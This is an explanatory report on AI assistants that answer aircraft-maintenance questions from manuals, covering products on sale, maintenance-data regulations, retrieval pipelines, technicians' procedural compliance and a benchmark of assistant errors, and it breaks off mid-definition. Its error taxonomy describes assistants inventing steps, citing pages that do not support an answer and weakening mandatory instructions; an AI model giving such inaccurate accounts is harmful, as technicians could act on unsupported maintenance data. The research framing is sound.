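# How document-grounded assistants should answer safety-critical maintenance questions

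## What is a document-grounded maintenance assistant, and what may a technician lawfully work from?

A document-grounded assistant is a language model that answers questions from passages retrieved from a fixed set of documents. In maintenance, those documents are a machine's manuals and parts lists, and the user is usually a technician in the middle of a job. The technician types or speaks a question in ordinary words and gets an answer of a sentence or two, often with a link to the source page.

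The selling point of a document-grounded maintenance assistant is speed, since an aircraft manual set runs to tens of thousands of pages and the answer to a small question may be in three different places. But the law requires aircraft technicians to work from particular documents, and text generated by a model is not one of them, even if it is correct.

### Assistants in use and on sale

Frontline, from the American company webAI, is a reasonably representative example of what a maintenance organisation could buy in 2026. In a product account of 11 August, webAI (2026) describes an assistant that runs on an iPad without a network connection and searches the full manual set for one aircraft type, about 34,000 pages. Each answer comes with its source page. Customers whose policy forbids generated text can use a citations-only mode, which shows the technician only the cited pages. According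 to the company, some of the most regulated maintenance operations start with this mode.

The company's headline figure, a fall in search time during a single engine change from up to 16 hours to as little as 20 minutes, is best read as a best case. According to Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes*, the customer was an unnamed European regional operation, and the saving covers only the search for instructions, not the work of replacing the engine. The 16 hours are also hard to reproduce. webAI's *The Future of Frontline Work in Aviation* reports that engineers made 37 trips to the documentation at around fifteen minutes each, or a little over nine hours in total.

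webAI reports 88.9% accuracy on 166 questions about a public, 5,244-page set of Air Force technical orders, which leaves roughly 18 questions without a correct answer. A blank, a wrong page and a wrong torque value would all count the same in such a score, though their consequences for maintenance are very different.

Aircraft manufacturers are moving the same way. Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, had an assistant called TAMI in its service centres by March 2025. Microsoft's *Textron Aviation enhances maintenance efficiency with Azure AI* (2025) reports that the library has more than 60,000 pages covering over 50 aircraft models, and relays the company's figure that troubleshooting which used to take up to 20 minutes now takes one or two. *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Boeing introduced a platform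 called Dataliner, built with Microsoft's AI tools, on 20 October 2026. Aviation Week's *Boeing Launches AI-Powered Data Platform For Digital Services* gives its purpose as connecting fragmented data to support fleet maintenance, which is broader than answering questions from a manual. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation among the first intended uses, though the tool is still only planned.

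### The documents and their parts

The main document is the aircraft maintenance manual, in which the manufacturer explains how to remove, install, adjust and test each part. The illustrated parts catalogue holds exploded drawings and part numbers. A service bulletin is a manufacturer's notice of an inspection or a modification, often for a limited range of serial numbers. An airworthiness directive is a compulsory order from an aviation authority. The task card, or work card, is the maintenance organisation's own sheet for one job, with spaces for signatures.

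*Annex I to ED Decision 2021/009/R* (2021), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives a longer list that includes wiring diagrams, repair manuals and troubleshooting manuals. For every item, the organisation responsible for the design must have issued the data, referred to it or found it acceptable. Which manual applies can also depend on where the part is. An engine has its own manual, but the aircraft's maintenance data may also apply to some work on an engine still fitted to the aircraft, so two genuine, current documents can be relevant to the same question.

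An answer drawn from a procedure is useful only if it takes account of the procedure's effectivity, revision, warnings and cautions. *Effectivity* is the set of aircraft, serial numbers or modification states the procedure applies to. Two aircraft of the same type may need different values for the same bolt because only one has been modified. The *revision* is the dated or numbered edition of the text, and an old revision may contain a value the manufacturer has withdrawn. *Warnings* (danger to people) and *cautions* (damage to equipment) come before the step they concern so that the technician reads them before starting it.

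*Conditional steps* apply only if the technician finds something, such as wear beyond a limit. *Cross-references* send the reader to another task for part of the work. A *sign-off* records that a named person has done or checked a step. All of these are part of the instruction, as is effectivity, because without it a technician can't tell which equipment a torque value applies to.

### The brake-nut example

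This example and its values are invented. A technician is refitting a brake unit and asks an assistant, "What's the torque for the brake-unit nut?" The maintenance manual gives two values, 45 newton-metres (N·m) for units before a certain modification and 60 N·m for units after it. The manual also has a warning, before the removal step, to discard the self-locking nut once it has been removed. A self-locking nut grips the thread by friction and can lose some of that grip each time it is removed.

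The question doesn't specify whether the unit has been modified, which determines the correct torque, or whether the nut has been used before. Tightening the nut to 45 N·m on a modified unit leaves it a quarter below the proper torque, while 60 N·m on an unmodified unit exceeds the proper torque by a third. Reusing the old nut is wrong even at the correct torque. An assistant could easily contribute to this last mistake, because the warning about the nut is in the removal instructions and a search for the installation torque may not retrieve it.

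Details this small have contributed to accidents. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the 2011 crash of a Eurocopter AS350-B2 helicopter near Las Vegas, which killed five people, including the pilot. US investigators traced the crash to maintenance. Personnel had not followed the guidance on reusing self-locking nuts, a split pin was missing or badly fitted, and the inspection afterwards was inadequate. The investigators also cited fatigue, work scheduling and technical documentation that lacked detail. Accurate retrieval would not fix the last problem, because the assistant would still be passing on an instruction that lacks detail.

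### What the law requires

In the United States, section 43.13(a) of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone maintaining an aircraft to use the "methods, techniques, and practices prescribed in the current manufacturer's maintenance manual", the manufacturer's equivalent instructions, or other methods acceptable to the head of the FAA (eCFR, *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*). Under paragraph (c), an airline's own maintenance manual normally counts as an acceptable way to comply. Key and colleagues take the rule to mean that technicians should follow written instructions exactly. By the estimates they collected, failure to do so contributes to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events.

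The European rule addresses the organisation. Under point 145.A.45(a), in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1963* (2021), an approved maintenance organisation must "hold and use applicable current maintenance data". British law keeps nearly the same wording. There, the UK CAA's *M.A.401 Maintenance data*, from the Civil Aviation Authority, spells out what the applicable data are:

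- requirements, standards and information from the authority itself
- airworthiness directives
- continuing-airworthiness instructions from the holders of the design approval and other organisations that publish them under the design rules
- instructions that the maintenance organisation has changed through its own approved procedure.

A generated paraphrase fits none of these. It may describe the manufacturer's instruction, but the manufacturer did not issue it, and the maintenance organisation did not change the instruction in the way the European rule permits. To modify an instruction, the organisation must follow a procedure in its exposition (the handbook that describes how the organisation works), show that the result is at least as good as the original, and tell the original author. A model that rewrites a step on request has done none of this, and will probably word the step differently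 for the next person who asks.

Similar rules apply to task cards. The organisation must either transcribe the maintenance data accurately onto the card or refer precisely to the task in the manual. The regulation allows computer-generated cards, but the database behind them must be protected against unauthorised alteration. A long or complex task must be divided into clear stages, which guidance in the UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.45(e) Maintenance data* ties to the points where work can be interrupted. One card format in the UK CAA's *AMC M.A.401(c) Maintenance data* has the mechanic record which data they used and its revision status. The mechanic would have to take that status from the source page, because a paraphrase of the page has none.

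The American rule, section 43.13(a), concerns *methods* rather than wording. Read alone, it arguably lets a technician work from a paraphrase, since one who fits a new nut and tightens it to the right value has used the manufacturer's method whether the number came from the page, a colleague or a chatbot. But the technician cannot tell that the paraphrase matches the manual without opening the manual, and is then working from the manual itself. An organisation could also write a plain-language version in advance, check it and put it through its approval procedure. That version would be a fixed, approved instruction for the assistant to reproduce.

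These rules concern what the technician relies on when doing the work, and nothing in them forbids an assistant from explaining or summarising. The sellers seem to accept this distinction. webAI tells customers that the technician gets the page and need not believe the AI, and Maintworld describes the tool as a way to find approved work instructions, not a replacement for them.

Maintenance organisations have two further duties, and an assistant can help with one while undermining the other. The UK CAA's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* requires the organisation to make the data readily available to maintenance personnel when they need it, and a good search tool does this better than a terminal across the hangar. The same rule, like its European counterpart, also requires procedures for recording any inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous instruction and notifying its author. An assistant that rewrites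 a muddled paragraph clearly may have guessed at the meaning, and it has also hidden a defect that somebody was supposed to report.

Under EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, whoever performs maintenance is responsible for the tasks performed, so responsibility does not move to the software. Before an aircraft returns to service, authorised certifying staff must verify that the organisation has properly carried out the work ordered. After any critical task, the organisation must also apply a method of catching errors.

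### How the assistant produces an answer

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches the documents and puts the best passages into the model's prompt, and the model generates an answer from them. Much of what can go wrong with the brake nut happens before the model generates any text.

Someone first loads the manuals, and software splits them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words or a page each. A split between the removal task and the installation task puts the warning about the nut in one passage and the torque values in another. A split within a table can separate a value from the column heading that gives its modification state. Frontline works with whole pages as images to keep figures and tables with the surrounding text, though a page boundary can still divide a procedure.

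Next, a trained model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question gets a vector too. A common way to compare a question *q* with a passage *d* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. This lets a system match the question "how tight" to a torque section that never uses the word "tight", an example webAI gives. Some systems store many vectors for each page. Frontline's full index takes about 17 gigabytes for 34,000 pages, or half a megabyte a page, whereas one vector of a thousand numbers takes about four kilobytes.

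Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to effectivity, however. If the manual prints the two brake-nut values in separate passages, those passages will differ in little more than a modification number and a torque, so they will score almost identically. Keyword search helps with exact strings such as part numbers, and many systems run it alongside the vector search. Filtering is more direct. Boeing's Toolbox software lets mechanics filter the manual library by individual aircraft and automatically updates Boeing manuals with approved revisions. An assistant that searched such a filtered, updated library would at least start from the right aircraft and edition. Frontline confines each collection to one domain, such as one aircraft type. This is coarser, because a single type can include both modified and unmodified brake units.

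The search may return dozens of passages. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, scores them again and keeps the best few. This step can also drop the warning, because a passage about removing a nut looks less relevant to a question about tightening it.

The software then assembles a prompt from the selected passages, the technician's question and standing instructions, typically to answer only from the passages and to indicate when they do not contain the answer. The model generates its reply one fragment at a time, choosing each according to its probability given everything before it. It can reproduce a sentence from the manual exactly, but nothing in the process forces it to. Researchers call an answer *faithful* if it agrees with the retrieved text, whether or not that text was the right one. For example, "Tighten the nut to 45 N·m" is faithful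 to the pre-modification passage but wrong for a modified brake.

The last step is the citation. Either the model writes a label for the passage it drew on, or the software attaches the retrieved pages itself. The technician sees a link in both cases. With the first method, the model can pick the wrong label. With the second, the link shows which pages the software supplied, but those pages may not support the sentence.

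### What an assistant can do with a question

For the brake nut, a system like this can return at least six kinds of response, one of which is an answer in fluent prose.

| Response | What the technician gets | In the brake-nut case |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the page | A link to the source and no answer | The installation page opens and the technician reads off the value |
| Quote | The manual's text, character for character | The torque step with both values and their conditions, plus the warning |
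| Paraphrase | The same content in new words | "Fit a new nut. 45 N·m if unmodified, 60 N·m if modified." |
| Ask | A question back | "Has this brake unit had the modification?" |
| Defer | A handover to a named person or authority | The question goes to the engineering department with the details so far |
| Refuse | No procedural answer, ideally with a reason | "I can't give a torque for this unit because its modification state is unknown." |

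Asking, deferring and refusing are all kinds of abstention, meaning that the assistant declines, at least for the moment, to give a procedural answer. A verbatim quotation here means an exact reproduction of the source. A model can produce text that looks like a quotation but differs from the manual by one digit, so the surest way to quote verbatim is for software to copy the stored text instead of having the model write it out.

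An assistant can also combine these responses. Frontline's ordinary mode gives a generated answer along with the page, while its citations-only mode only locates the page. An assistant might ask the technician about the modification, then quote the matching step and the warning together. That works only if the technician can find the answer on a plate on the unit or in the aircraft's records. If neither settles it, the assistant cannot safely give any torque value, and the question has to go to someone who can establish which brake unit is on the aircraft.

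## How do technicians misread, skip or depart from written procedures?

Accident investigators and researchers usually classify every departure from a maintenance manual as failure to follow procedures. That category combines four different behaviours: never opening the manual, misunderstanding it, leaving out a step, and knowingly doing the job another way. An assistant that finds the right page quickly can help a technician who would not otherwise have looked, but it does little for one who has read the page and disagrees with it.

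### What the headline figure counts

The FAA review by Key and colleagues gives a range of 40.5% to 87% of maintenance-related events. The range is wide partly because the review pools thirteen sources, published between 1995 and 2016, that used different databases, aircraft types and years. Some researchers used accident files, which are detailed but few. Others used reports that technicians chose to submit, and nobody knows how well those represent unreported errors. The highest figure comes from three studies by one research group, two of them on US naval aircraft.

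The definition is also broad, because forgetting a step counts the same as ignoring it. Key and colleagues give the same range again for unintentional errors alone, so the figure cannot show how much of the problem is deliberate. They separately estimate that 16% to 34% of failures to follow procedures are wilful.

All of these numbers come from cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often technicians depart from the manual on jobs that turn out fine. That evidence has to come from surveys and from watching people work.

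### Not opening the document

Most technicians say they consult the manual for unfamiliar jobs, but they report being less consistent about checking parts. For *Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report*, Chaparro, Groff and colleagues (2002) surveyed 377 US technicians, who had an average of 14 years' experience and mostly worked at major operators. On unfamiliar jobs, 86% said they rarely or never worked without consulting the manual, compared with 91% in an earlier Australian survey. A third of the US technicians said they at least occasionally chose a part without checking the parts catalogue, and the Australian figure was almost the same.

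*An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008), a review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how a British Airways BAC-111 lost a windscreen in flight in 1990. A shift manager had fitted the windscreen at night without checking the manual thoroughly or opening the parts catalogue. He chose the bolts by matching them against an old one, which he assumed was right. Most of the new bolts were about 0.66 mm too narrow, and when the windscreen blew out, it left the pilot partly outside the aircraft.

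Some technicians consult a "black book", a private notebook of maintenance data, instead of the written procedures. In a survey that Hobbs cites, about half of airline maintenance personnel had used one within the previous six months. The share among railway mechanics was about 70%. A notebook is quick to use, but its owner may not hear that the manufacturer has withdrawn a value recorded in it.

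Other technicians open the manual only to look up a number. The Airbus briefing note *Maintenance Documentation* (SKYbrary, 2010) reports that researchers watched a team change an engine and found that the technicians consulted the manual mostly for facts such as torque values and less for technique. The brake-nut question is this type of request. The technician believes that only the number is missing because the method is familiar, but the method includes an instruction to discard the old nut.

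Technicians at three airline facilities also told Chaparro and colleagues in interviews that finding the right page could take as much as half of the total time on a job, though this is a subjective, upper estimate. Their most common complaint was about effectivity, because they often had to check the aircraft's tail number against a list of every possible option and modification before starting work. Another was that information about one component could be split between chapters. Fuel tanks are inside the wings, for example, so a part might appear in a drawing in the fuel chapter while its procedure was in the chapter on wings.

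Key and colleagues mention technicians who avoid the manual because their coworkers treat using it as a lack of skill or confidence. Researchers who observed and interviewed 13 aircraft technicians described the decision to use a document as a conflict between safety, legality and efficiency. The sample was too small to estimate how often each priority prevails, and the researchers presented the idea as a starting point for further work.

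### Reading and misreading

The most detailed measurements of how technicians read a procedure come from *Differences between Experts and Novices in the Use of Aircraft Maintenance Documentation* (Paris, Casanova and colleagues, 2024). In a hangar, 22 technicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they inspected a brake unit on an Airbus helicopter. The procedure for removing parts to reach the unit, inspecting it and putting everything back filled 21 printed pages. Ten technicians were experts with an average of 30 years' experience, and twelve were trainees with about seven months. The eye data were usable for 17 of the 22.

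The expert technicians went back and forth between the document and the helicopter 88 times on average during the job, and the novices 202 times. Each look at the document lasted 10.8 seconds on average, with no significant difference between the groups. That is enough time to read roughly 36 to 72 words at the speed Paris and colleagues give for good readers, 200 to 400 words a minute. Over the whole job, the experts spent 71.6% less time on the document than the novices.

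Both groups read the most at the beginning. While removing parts, the novices spent nearly 25 minutes on the document and the experts under six. During installation, the novices spent about 13 minutes and the experts about four. Paris and colleagues suggest that technicians use this early reading to plan the whole job as well as to carry out the first steps.

The brake-nut warning is in the removal instructions, where technicians in the study read the most. A technician who works through the printed procedure should see it, though they still have to remember it at installation. But if they open an assistant only when it is time to use the torque wrench, they may never see the warning.

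The study provides limited evidence about error. The researchers judged the work by whether the technician completed the task and left the helicopter fit to fly, and did not count misreadings. All 22 technicians used the document, but they had received it at the start and knew that the glasses were recording where they looked. Technicians on an ordinary night shift might use it differently.

Technicians can read a warning and still not follow it. The team in the engine change had to pull 58 circuit breakers, and under one warning they had to pull certain breakers before another one to keep a fuel valve from opening. The list of breakers was on the page after the warning, arranged by panel position rather than in the required order. According to SKYbrary, the team noticed the warning but did not apply it when pulling the breakers, and fuel spilled. An assistant could show the warning and the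 list on one screen, but it would be worse than the paper if it retrieved the list alone.

In a survey by Chaparro and colleagues, 25% of technicians said that unclear or misleading instructions had led them to adjust or rig a system wrongly, 20% said they had assembled a component wrongly for this reason, and 18% said parts had been damaged. These percentages count only people who answered "occasionally" or more often, so they exclude those who had rarely had the problem. They also depend on the technicians' own view of what was at fault, and someone who misread a clear instruction may well remember it as unclear.

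Even a short, simple sentence can be misunderstood. Chaparro and colleagues give the example of a British writer who tells the reader to inspect a fuel tank with a torch, which an American might take to mean a flame. Simplified Technical English, a restricted vocabulary and grammar for manuals, is meant to prevent such confusion.

### Leaving out a step

Omissions are the most common type of error, or close to it, in several collections of maintenance errors. Hobbs cites a Boeing database in which the most common errors were missing parts and incomplete installation. He also cites an analysis of more than 1,000 reports to a confidential NASA reporting system, in which the most common problem was omitting a required service procedure.

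Many skipped steps are memory lapses, typically after an interruption. In one incident report that Hobbs reproduces, a technician had put a locking pin in an aircraft's nose landing gear as an extra precaution. While the technician was packing up, a catering worker asked for help connecting power to another aircraft. The technician forgot the pin, and after take-off the crew found that they could not retract the gear. Hobbs reports that memory lapses among maintenance technicians are most frequent around three or four in the morning. An assistant that only answers questions can do little to prevent these lapses, because a technician who has forgotten a step will not ask about it.

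In the 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas, the reused nut and the missing or badly fitted split pin were part of the same connection, which failed in flight. A control rod then separated from one of the servos, the powered units that help the pilot move the rotor controls, and the helicopter became uncontrollable. The mechanic and the inspector were both fatigued, and the official finding, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, also includes the lack of clearly delineated steps for the task and its inspection. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Control, Sundance Helicopters, Inc., Eurocopter AS350-B2, N37SH, Near Las Vegas* (2013), lists the need for work cards with such steps among its safety issues. A card with one signature for the whole job has no separate step at which a tired person might notice a missing pin.

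The other well-known case began with a misunderstanding. Air Midwest flight 5481, a Beechcraft 1900D, crashed shortly after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, on 8 January 2003, killing all 21 people on board. According to Hobbs's summary of the NTSB investigation, the aircraft was overloaded and tail-heavy, and its elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down, had only about half of its nose-down travel.

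Just over 24 hours earlier, a technician had checked the tension of the elevator cables. He was doing the task for the first time, and a quality inspector was training him. They found the tension too low. The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting it, and the manufacturer required the whole rigging procedure, but the two men thought they needed only the steps that dealt with tension. They skipped a step that compared the elevator's position with a reading from the flight data recorder, which might have shown them that tightening the cables had restricted the elevator. The aircraft then made nine flights without trouble, with fewer passengers and its weight further forward than on the tenth.

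The mistake was understandable because, as Chaparro and colleagues note, some procedures call for only selected steps of another task, and technicians are therefore used to picking steps out. An assistant could easily select the same steps, because a question about cable tension resembles the steps about tension more closely than it resembles the check against the flight recorder.

### Doing the job another way

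The best estimate of how often technicians knowingly depart from the manual comes from ADAMS, a European research project on human factors in aircraft maintenance. *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations* (McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues, 2000) describes how researchers visited four maintenance organisations and approached technicians who had just finished a task, as they came back from the aircraft or returned a task card to its rack. In 286 completed questionnaires, technicians reported whether they had consulted the official procedure, whether they had followed it and, if not, why not.

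Hobbs reports that 34% of technicians acknowledged they had not followed the formal procedures on their most recent task. Asking about a single job minutes after it ended relies less on memory than asking about habits, and it gives something close to a rate per task. The true rate may be higher, since some people will not admit a breach to a visiting researcher.

Compliance did not differ between the four organisations, although the ways they managed safety did. McDonald and colleagues interpret this as a sign that aircraft technicians share a professional culture across employers. If they are right, a single employer will find it hard to change compliance by buying software or rewriting a policy.

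Surveys about habits produce higher percentages. In the survey by Chaparro and colleagues, 62% said they had at least occasionally done a job in a way they considered better than the manual's. Hobbs cites an Australian survey in which over 30% of licensed engineers had signed off a task before it was complete, and over 90% had done a task without the correct tools or equipment. These are percentages of people who have ever done such things or do them occasionally, so they aren't directly comparable with the 34%.

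Technicians in the ADAMS study usually departed from procedures because another way was easier or quicker, or because the procedure was unclear. SKYbrary's list of reasons includes the beliefs that some steps are unnecessary and remain only because of particular past incidents, and that others can safely be combined or done out of order. Technicians also felt that managers ignored shortcuts until something went wrong, then held the technician responsible. In surveys that Key and colleagues cite, 75% to 80% of maintenance personnel believed they could not finish the job in time if they followed every procedure.

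### Faults in the manuals

Technicians are sometimes right to find fault with the manual. Outright errors seem fairly uncommon, since 54% of respondents to a survey by Chaparro and colleagues had never or rarely found one in the text, and about two-thirds said the same of the illustrations and diagrams. But 47% disagreed that the manual described the easiest way to do a procedure, and 54% disagreed that its writers understood how technicians did maintenance.

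*Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals* (Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro, 2008), a later study from the same university, Wichita State, examined requests that four aircraft manufacturers had received for changes to their manuals. The researchers obtained 467 request forms from the manufacturers and sorted the 879 requests in them by type.

| Type of request | Average share across the four manufacturers | What it concerned |
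|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 42.5% | Missing, wrong or badly ordered steps, checks and warnings |
| Language | 29.9% | Unclear wording, and incorrect information within a step |
| Technical | 16.5% | Tools, parts, values and tolerances |
| Graphics | 8.1% | Diagrams, dimensions and captions |
| Effectivity | 12% at one manufacturer, none at the others | Which aircraft the procedure applied to |

About half of the requests were for the manufacturer to add something, and fewer than a tenth were for a deletion. This is a little surprising, given the complaint that manuals contain unnecessary steps. It may be because technicians can skip a step they think is unnecessary but have to contact someone when a missing step leaves them stuck.

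Rogers and colleagues point out that submitting a request is optional, so the forms do not record every problem. In the earlier survey, 53% of technicians said they reported problems only occasionally, rarely or never. Some told the interviewers that nothing changed when they reported a problem. The FAA does not make up for this underreporting, because it has to accept a manual as part of the maintenance programme but does not approve each procedure in it.

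A wrong drawing contributed to another fatal crash of a Beechcraft 1900D, about eight months after the Air Midwest accident. Rogers and colleagues quote the NTSB's finding that maintenance personnel had improperly replaced a cable in the elevator trim system, which reversed the system, and that the functional check afterwards was inadequate. Trim holds the nose at a chosen angle without constant pressure on the controls. With the system reversed, a command to trim the nose down trims it up. The contributing factors were that the crew did not follow their checklist and that the manufacturer's maintenance manual incorrectly depicted the drum that moves the trim cable.

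An assistant that displayed that drawing or described it accurately would have been faithful to its source. Only a check of the aircraft itself protects against this kind of fault.

### Error or adaptation?

Researchers disagree about how to view technicians who knowingly depart from a procedure. Some see this as an error to eliminate through discipline, training, supervision or better manuals. Airbus takes this position in SKYbrary's note, advising against using a "better way" until the manufacturer has confirmed it.

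The best argument for this view is that a procedure can contain knowledge the technician lacks. In the late 1970s, using a forklift to support the engine and its mounting during replacement became standard practice for DC-10s at one airline. Rogers and colleagues recount that the forklift sometimes caused structural damage, and that one of the aircraft later lost an engine on take-off and crashed, killing everyone on board. The practice had become routine before the accident, and the mis-rigged Air Midwest aircraft likewise flew nine times without incident. A technician's experience that a shortcut works is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially because technicians seldom learn what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

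Hobbs reports some statistical evidence that engineers who frequently violate procedures are more likely to be involved in a maintenance incident. This is only an association. People with the hardest jobs or the tightest schedules may both break more rules and have more incidents.

The other view is that skilled people depart from procedures when the rules do not fit the situation. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in 2003 that applying a procedure takes judgement about when and how it fits, and that a worker can go wrong either by adapting it badly or by failing to adapt it when the situation calls for it. Andrew Hale and David Borys compared the two views in a 2013 review of research on safety rules, and argued that the people who use the rules should help write and revise them.

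The strongest evidence about departures from procedure in aircraft maintenance is that technicians often cannot carry out a procedure as the manual describes it. Rogers and colleagues say that a structure or system the procedure doesn't mention is commonly in the way. Key and colleagues add that workers in dispute with an employer sometimes follow every procedure strictly instead of striking. This would put no pressure on the employer if the procedures described how the work is normally done.

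Treating departures only as individual failings also has a poor record. In 1983 an Eastern Airlines jet with 172 people on board lost power from all three engines because technicians had fitted oil-system detectors without their sealing rings and the oil had leaked away. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. Hobbs reports that the airline had already had 12 incidents with these seals and detectors in 20 months. Each time, management had blamed the mechanics rather than the procedure and responded with discipline and training. But adaptation also contributed to the failure. The technicians had relied on an unwritten norm that detectors came with the rings already on. That norm failed when the foreman's office, which usually supplied the detectors, had none and one of the technicians got them from the stock room instead.

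The survey and accident figures are compatible with departures from procedure being nearly harmless on average and with their being very dangerous. Suppose that technicians depart from the procedure on 34% of ordinary tasks, as in the ADAMS survey, and that departures play a part in 40.5% of events, the bottom of the FAA range. The odds of finding a departure would then be only about 1.3 times higher in an event than in an ordinary task. At 87%, the top of the range, they would be about 13 times higher. This calculation is rough because investigators count only departures that they think contributed, and their figure includes forgotten steps, which technicians answering a survey may not know about.

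Whether anyone else finds out about the departure seems to matter most. McDonald and colleagues, quoted by Key and colleagues, accept that technicians' professional culture gives them the flexibility to deal with situations nobody planned for. But they worry that once the difference between the official way and the actual way becomes routine, it "becomes impervious to scrutiny". If a technician sends a better method to the manufacturer, engineers can test it and perhaps put it in the manual, whereas a method kept in a black book helps its owner but nobody checks it.

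The argument for adapting procedures does not justify improvisation by an assistant, because it depends on the judgement of a skilled person who can see the aircraft and feel that a bracket is in the way. An assistant has only the documents and a typed question. If the procedure does not fit, the assistant can usefully help the technician reach the people who are allowed to change it.

### What an assistant could change

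Assistants could help most clearly by making search faster. A technician who can look something up in a minute instead of half an hour has less reason to rely on memory or a notebook. An assistant that knows which aircraft is in the hangar could also remove much of the work of determining which instructions apply to it, and could gather subtasks scattered across a manual's chapters.

The size of this benefit is uncertain, though. The Wichita State survey is from 2002, when many technicians still used paper or microfilm, and 68% of them already wanted electronic manuals, mostly for faster searching. By 2010, Airbus's electronic manuals could filter their data to a single aircraft and link text to illustrations. A maintenance organisation with good software like this will gain less from an assistant than one that still uses paper manuals.

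An assistant could also help technicians understand procedures. Rogers and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 60% of technicians had carried on with an unfamiliar task although they were not sure they were doing it correctly. When a procedure confused the American technicians, 78% had asked a colleague and 64% had worked out for themselves how to proceed. They could ask an assistant too, even at four in the morning, when a colleague may not be available. It could also help with steps that seem pointless. Airbus thinks it important that technicians understand precisely why a procedure is as it is, and an assistant could pass on the reason for a step if the documents contain it, but otherwise it would be guessing.

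Short answers also suit the way technicians read while they work, in looks of about ten seconds, but they suit the start of a job less well. The novices in the helicopter study spent over half of the first step reading, apparently to work out the whole task. A trainee who asks an assistant for each step may never gain that understanding. Nobody in the study used an assistant, so this risk still needs to be tested.

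Many of the reasons people depart from procedures are beyond an assistant's control. In one survey that Key and colleagues cite, 74% of respondents said time pressure was likely to harm compliance with safety rules, 70% said the same of staff numbers and 41% of workload. Faster searching saves a little time, unless managers respond by shortening the schedule. It doesn't add staff, and it would not have made the mechanic and inspector in Las Vegas less tired.

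People, above all supervisors, influence norms. Key and colleagues describe a three-year study in which non-compliance fell as managers, supervisors and co-workers walked around the workplace, watched technicians work, praised safe behaviour and questioned unsafe behaviour.

Sometimes technicians already know what the manual requires. Hobbs reproduces a report to the NASA system about an Airbus A320 that arrived with its nose landing-gear strut completely deflated. The previous station had found the same fault and done a quick service, after which the manual called for a full service at the next opportunity. The two mechanics on duty believed a full service was necessary, but their station's maintenance manager insisted on another quick one, so they topped up the strut with nitrogen and the aircraft left.

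## What mistakes do assistants make when they answer from manuals?

An assistant's wrong answer often contains only real instructions from the manual. The assistant may have chosen one that doesn't fit the technician's situation, or left out one that does. In the most detailed test of this so far, ten language models invented a step in 2.2% to 8.6% of their replies to remarks that the procedure did not cover. They recommended a real step that the remark did not call for in 15.7% to 67.4% of those replies.

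A technician who checks the manual won't find an invented step there, but may miss a misapplied one because it appears in the manual just as the assistant described it.

### Kinds of error

In the brake-nut example, a good answer gives the correct torque for a unit with or without the modification, whichever applies, and tells the technician to fit a new nut. An assistant can get this wrong in at least seven ways.

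| Error | What happens | In the brake-nut case |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The answer contains a step or value that the documents do not | "Tighten to 52 N·m" |
| Omitted step or warning | Everything in the answer is right, but something necessary is missing | "60 N·m for a modified unit", with nothing about a new nut |
| Wrong effectivity or revision | The answer is right for another aircraft, modification state or edition | "45 N·m" for a modified unit, or a value the manufacturer has withdrawn |
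| Misread table or figure | A value comes from the wrong row, column or label | The two columns change places, so modified units get 45 N·m |
| Memory overriding the page | The model answers from its training instead of the retrieved text | "You can reuse the nut if it still grips" |
| Forced mapping | The answer is a real step that does not apply to what the technician reported | The technician can't read the modification plate, and the assistant replies "Tighten to 45 N·m" |
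| Weakened instruction | A requirement turns into advice | "It's best to fit a new nut" |

Different faults can produce the same wrong number. If an assistant gives the value for unmodified brakes, 45 N·m, when asked about a modified one, the search may have returned only the passage on unmodified units (a search failure). The software may have lost the column headings when it loaded the table (a reading failure). Or the model may have had both values in the prompt and chosen the wrong one (a generation failure). These faults need different fixes, and a better model won't help if the search doesn't return the right page.

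Automatic checks usually compare the answer with the retrieved text. They should catch an invented torque value, and often a rule of thumb the model learned elsewhere. But they will pass an answer that gives the correct torque of 60 N·m and omits the need for a new nut. They will also pass "45 N·m" for a modified unit if the search returned only the passage on unmodified units. An assistant can also invent a quotation or cite a page that doesn't support its sentence, which makes any of these errors more convincing.

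### Remarks that the procedure does not cover

Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) introduced the term *forced mapping* in *DIAGFLOWBENCH* and built a test to measure it. They started with 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from one consumer manufacturer's maintenance documents, covering jobs such as conveyor-belt tracking and inspection camera calibration. The flowcharts had 31 steps on average, and the largest had 60.

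A language model then wrote 838 pairs of conversations in which a technician works through a flowchart with an assistant. In one conversation of each pair, the technician reports only things the flowchart allows for, while in the other the technician also makes about two remarks the flowchart doesn't allow for. Roughly half of the conversations imitate someone typing quickly on a tablet, with typos and abbreviations. A second automatic pass checked the remarks, and human reviewers removed the few that sounded unnatural.

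The definitions are easiest to follow with a small flowchart for the brake nut. Let *V* be the set of all its steps, and let *L(v)* be the set of observations that lead onward from step *v*. At the step "Check the modification plate", *L(v)* has two members. "Modified" leads to the 60 N·m step and "unmodified" leads to the 45 N·m step. A technician's remark *o* at step *v* is then one of two things:

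- *on-procedure* if *o* ⊨ ℓ for some observation ℓ in *L(v)*
- *off-procedure* if *o* ⊭ ℓ for every observation ℓ in *L(v)*

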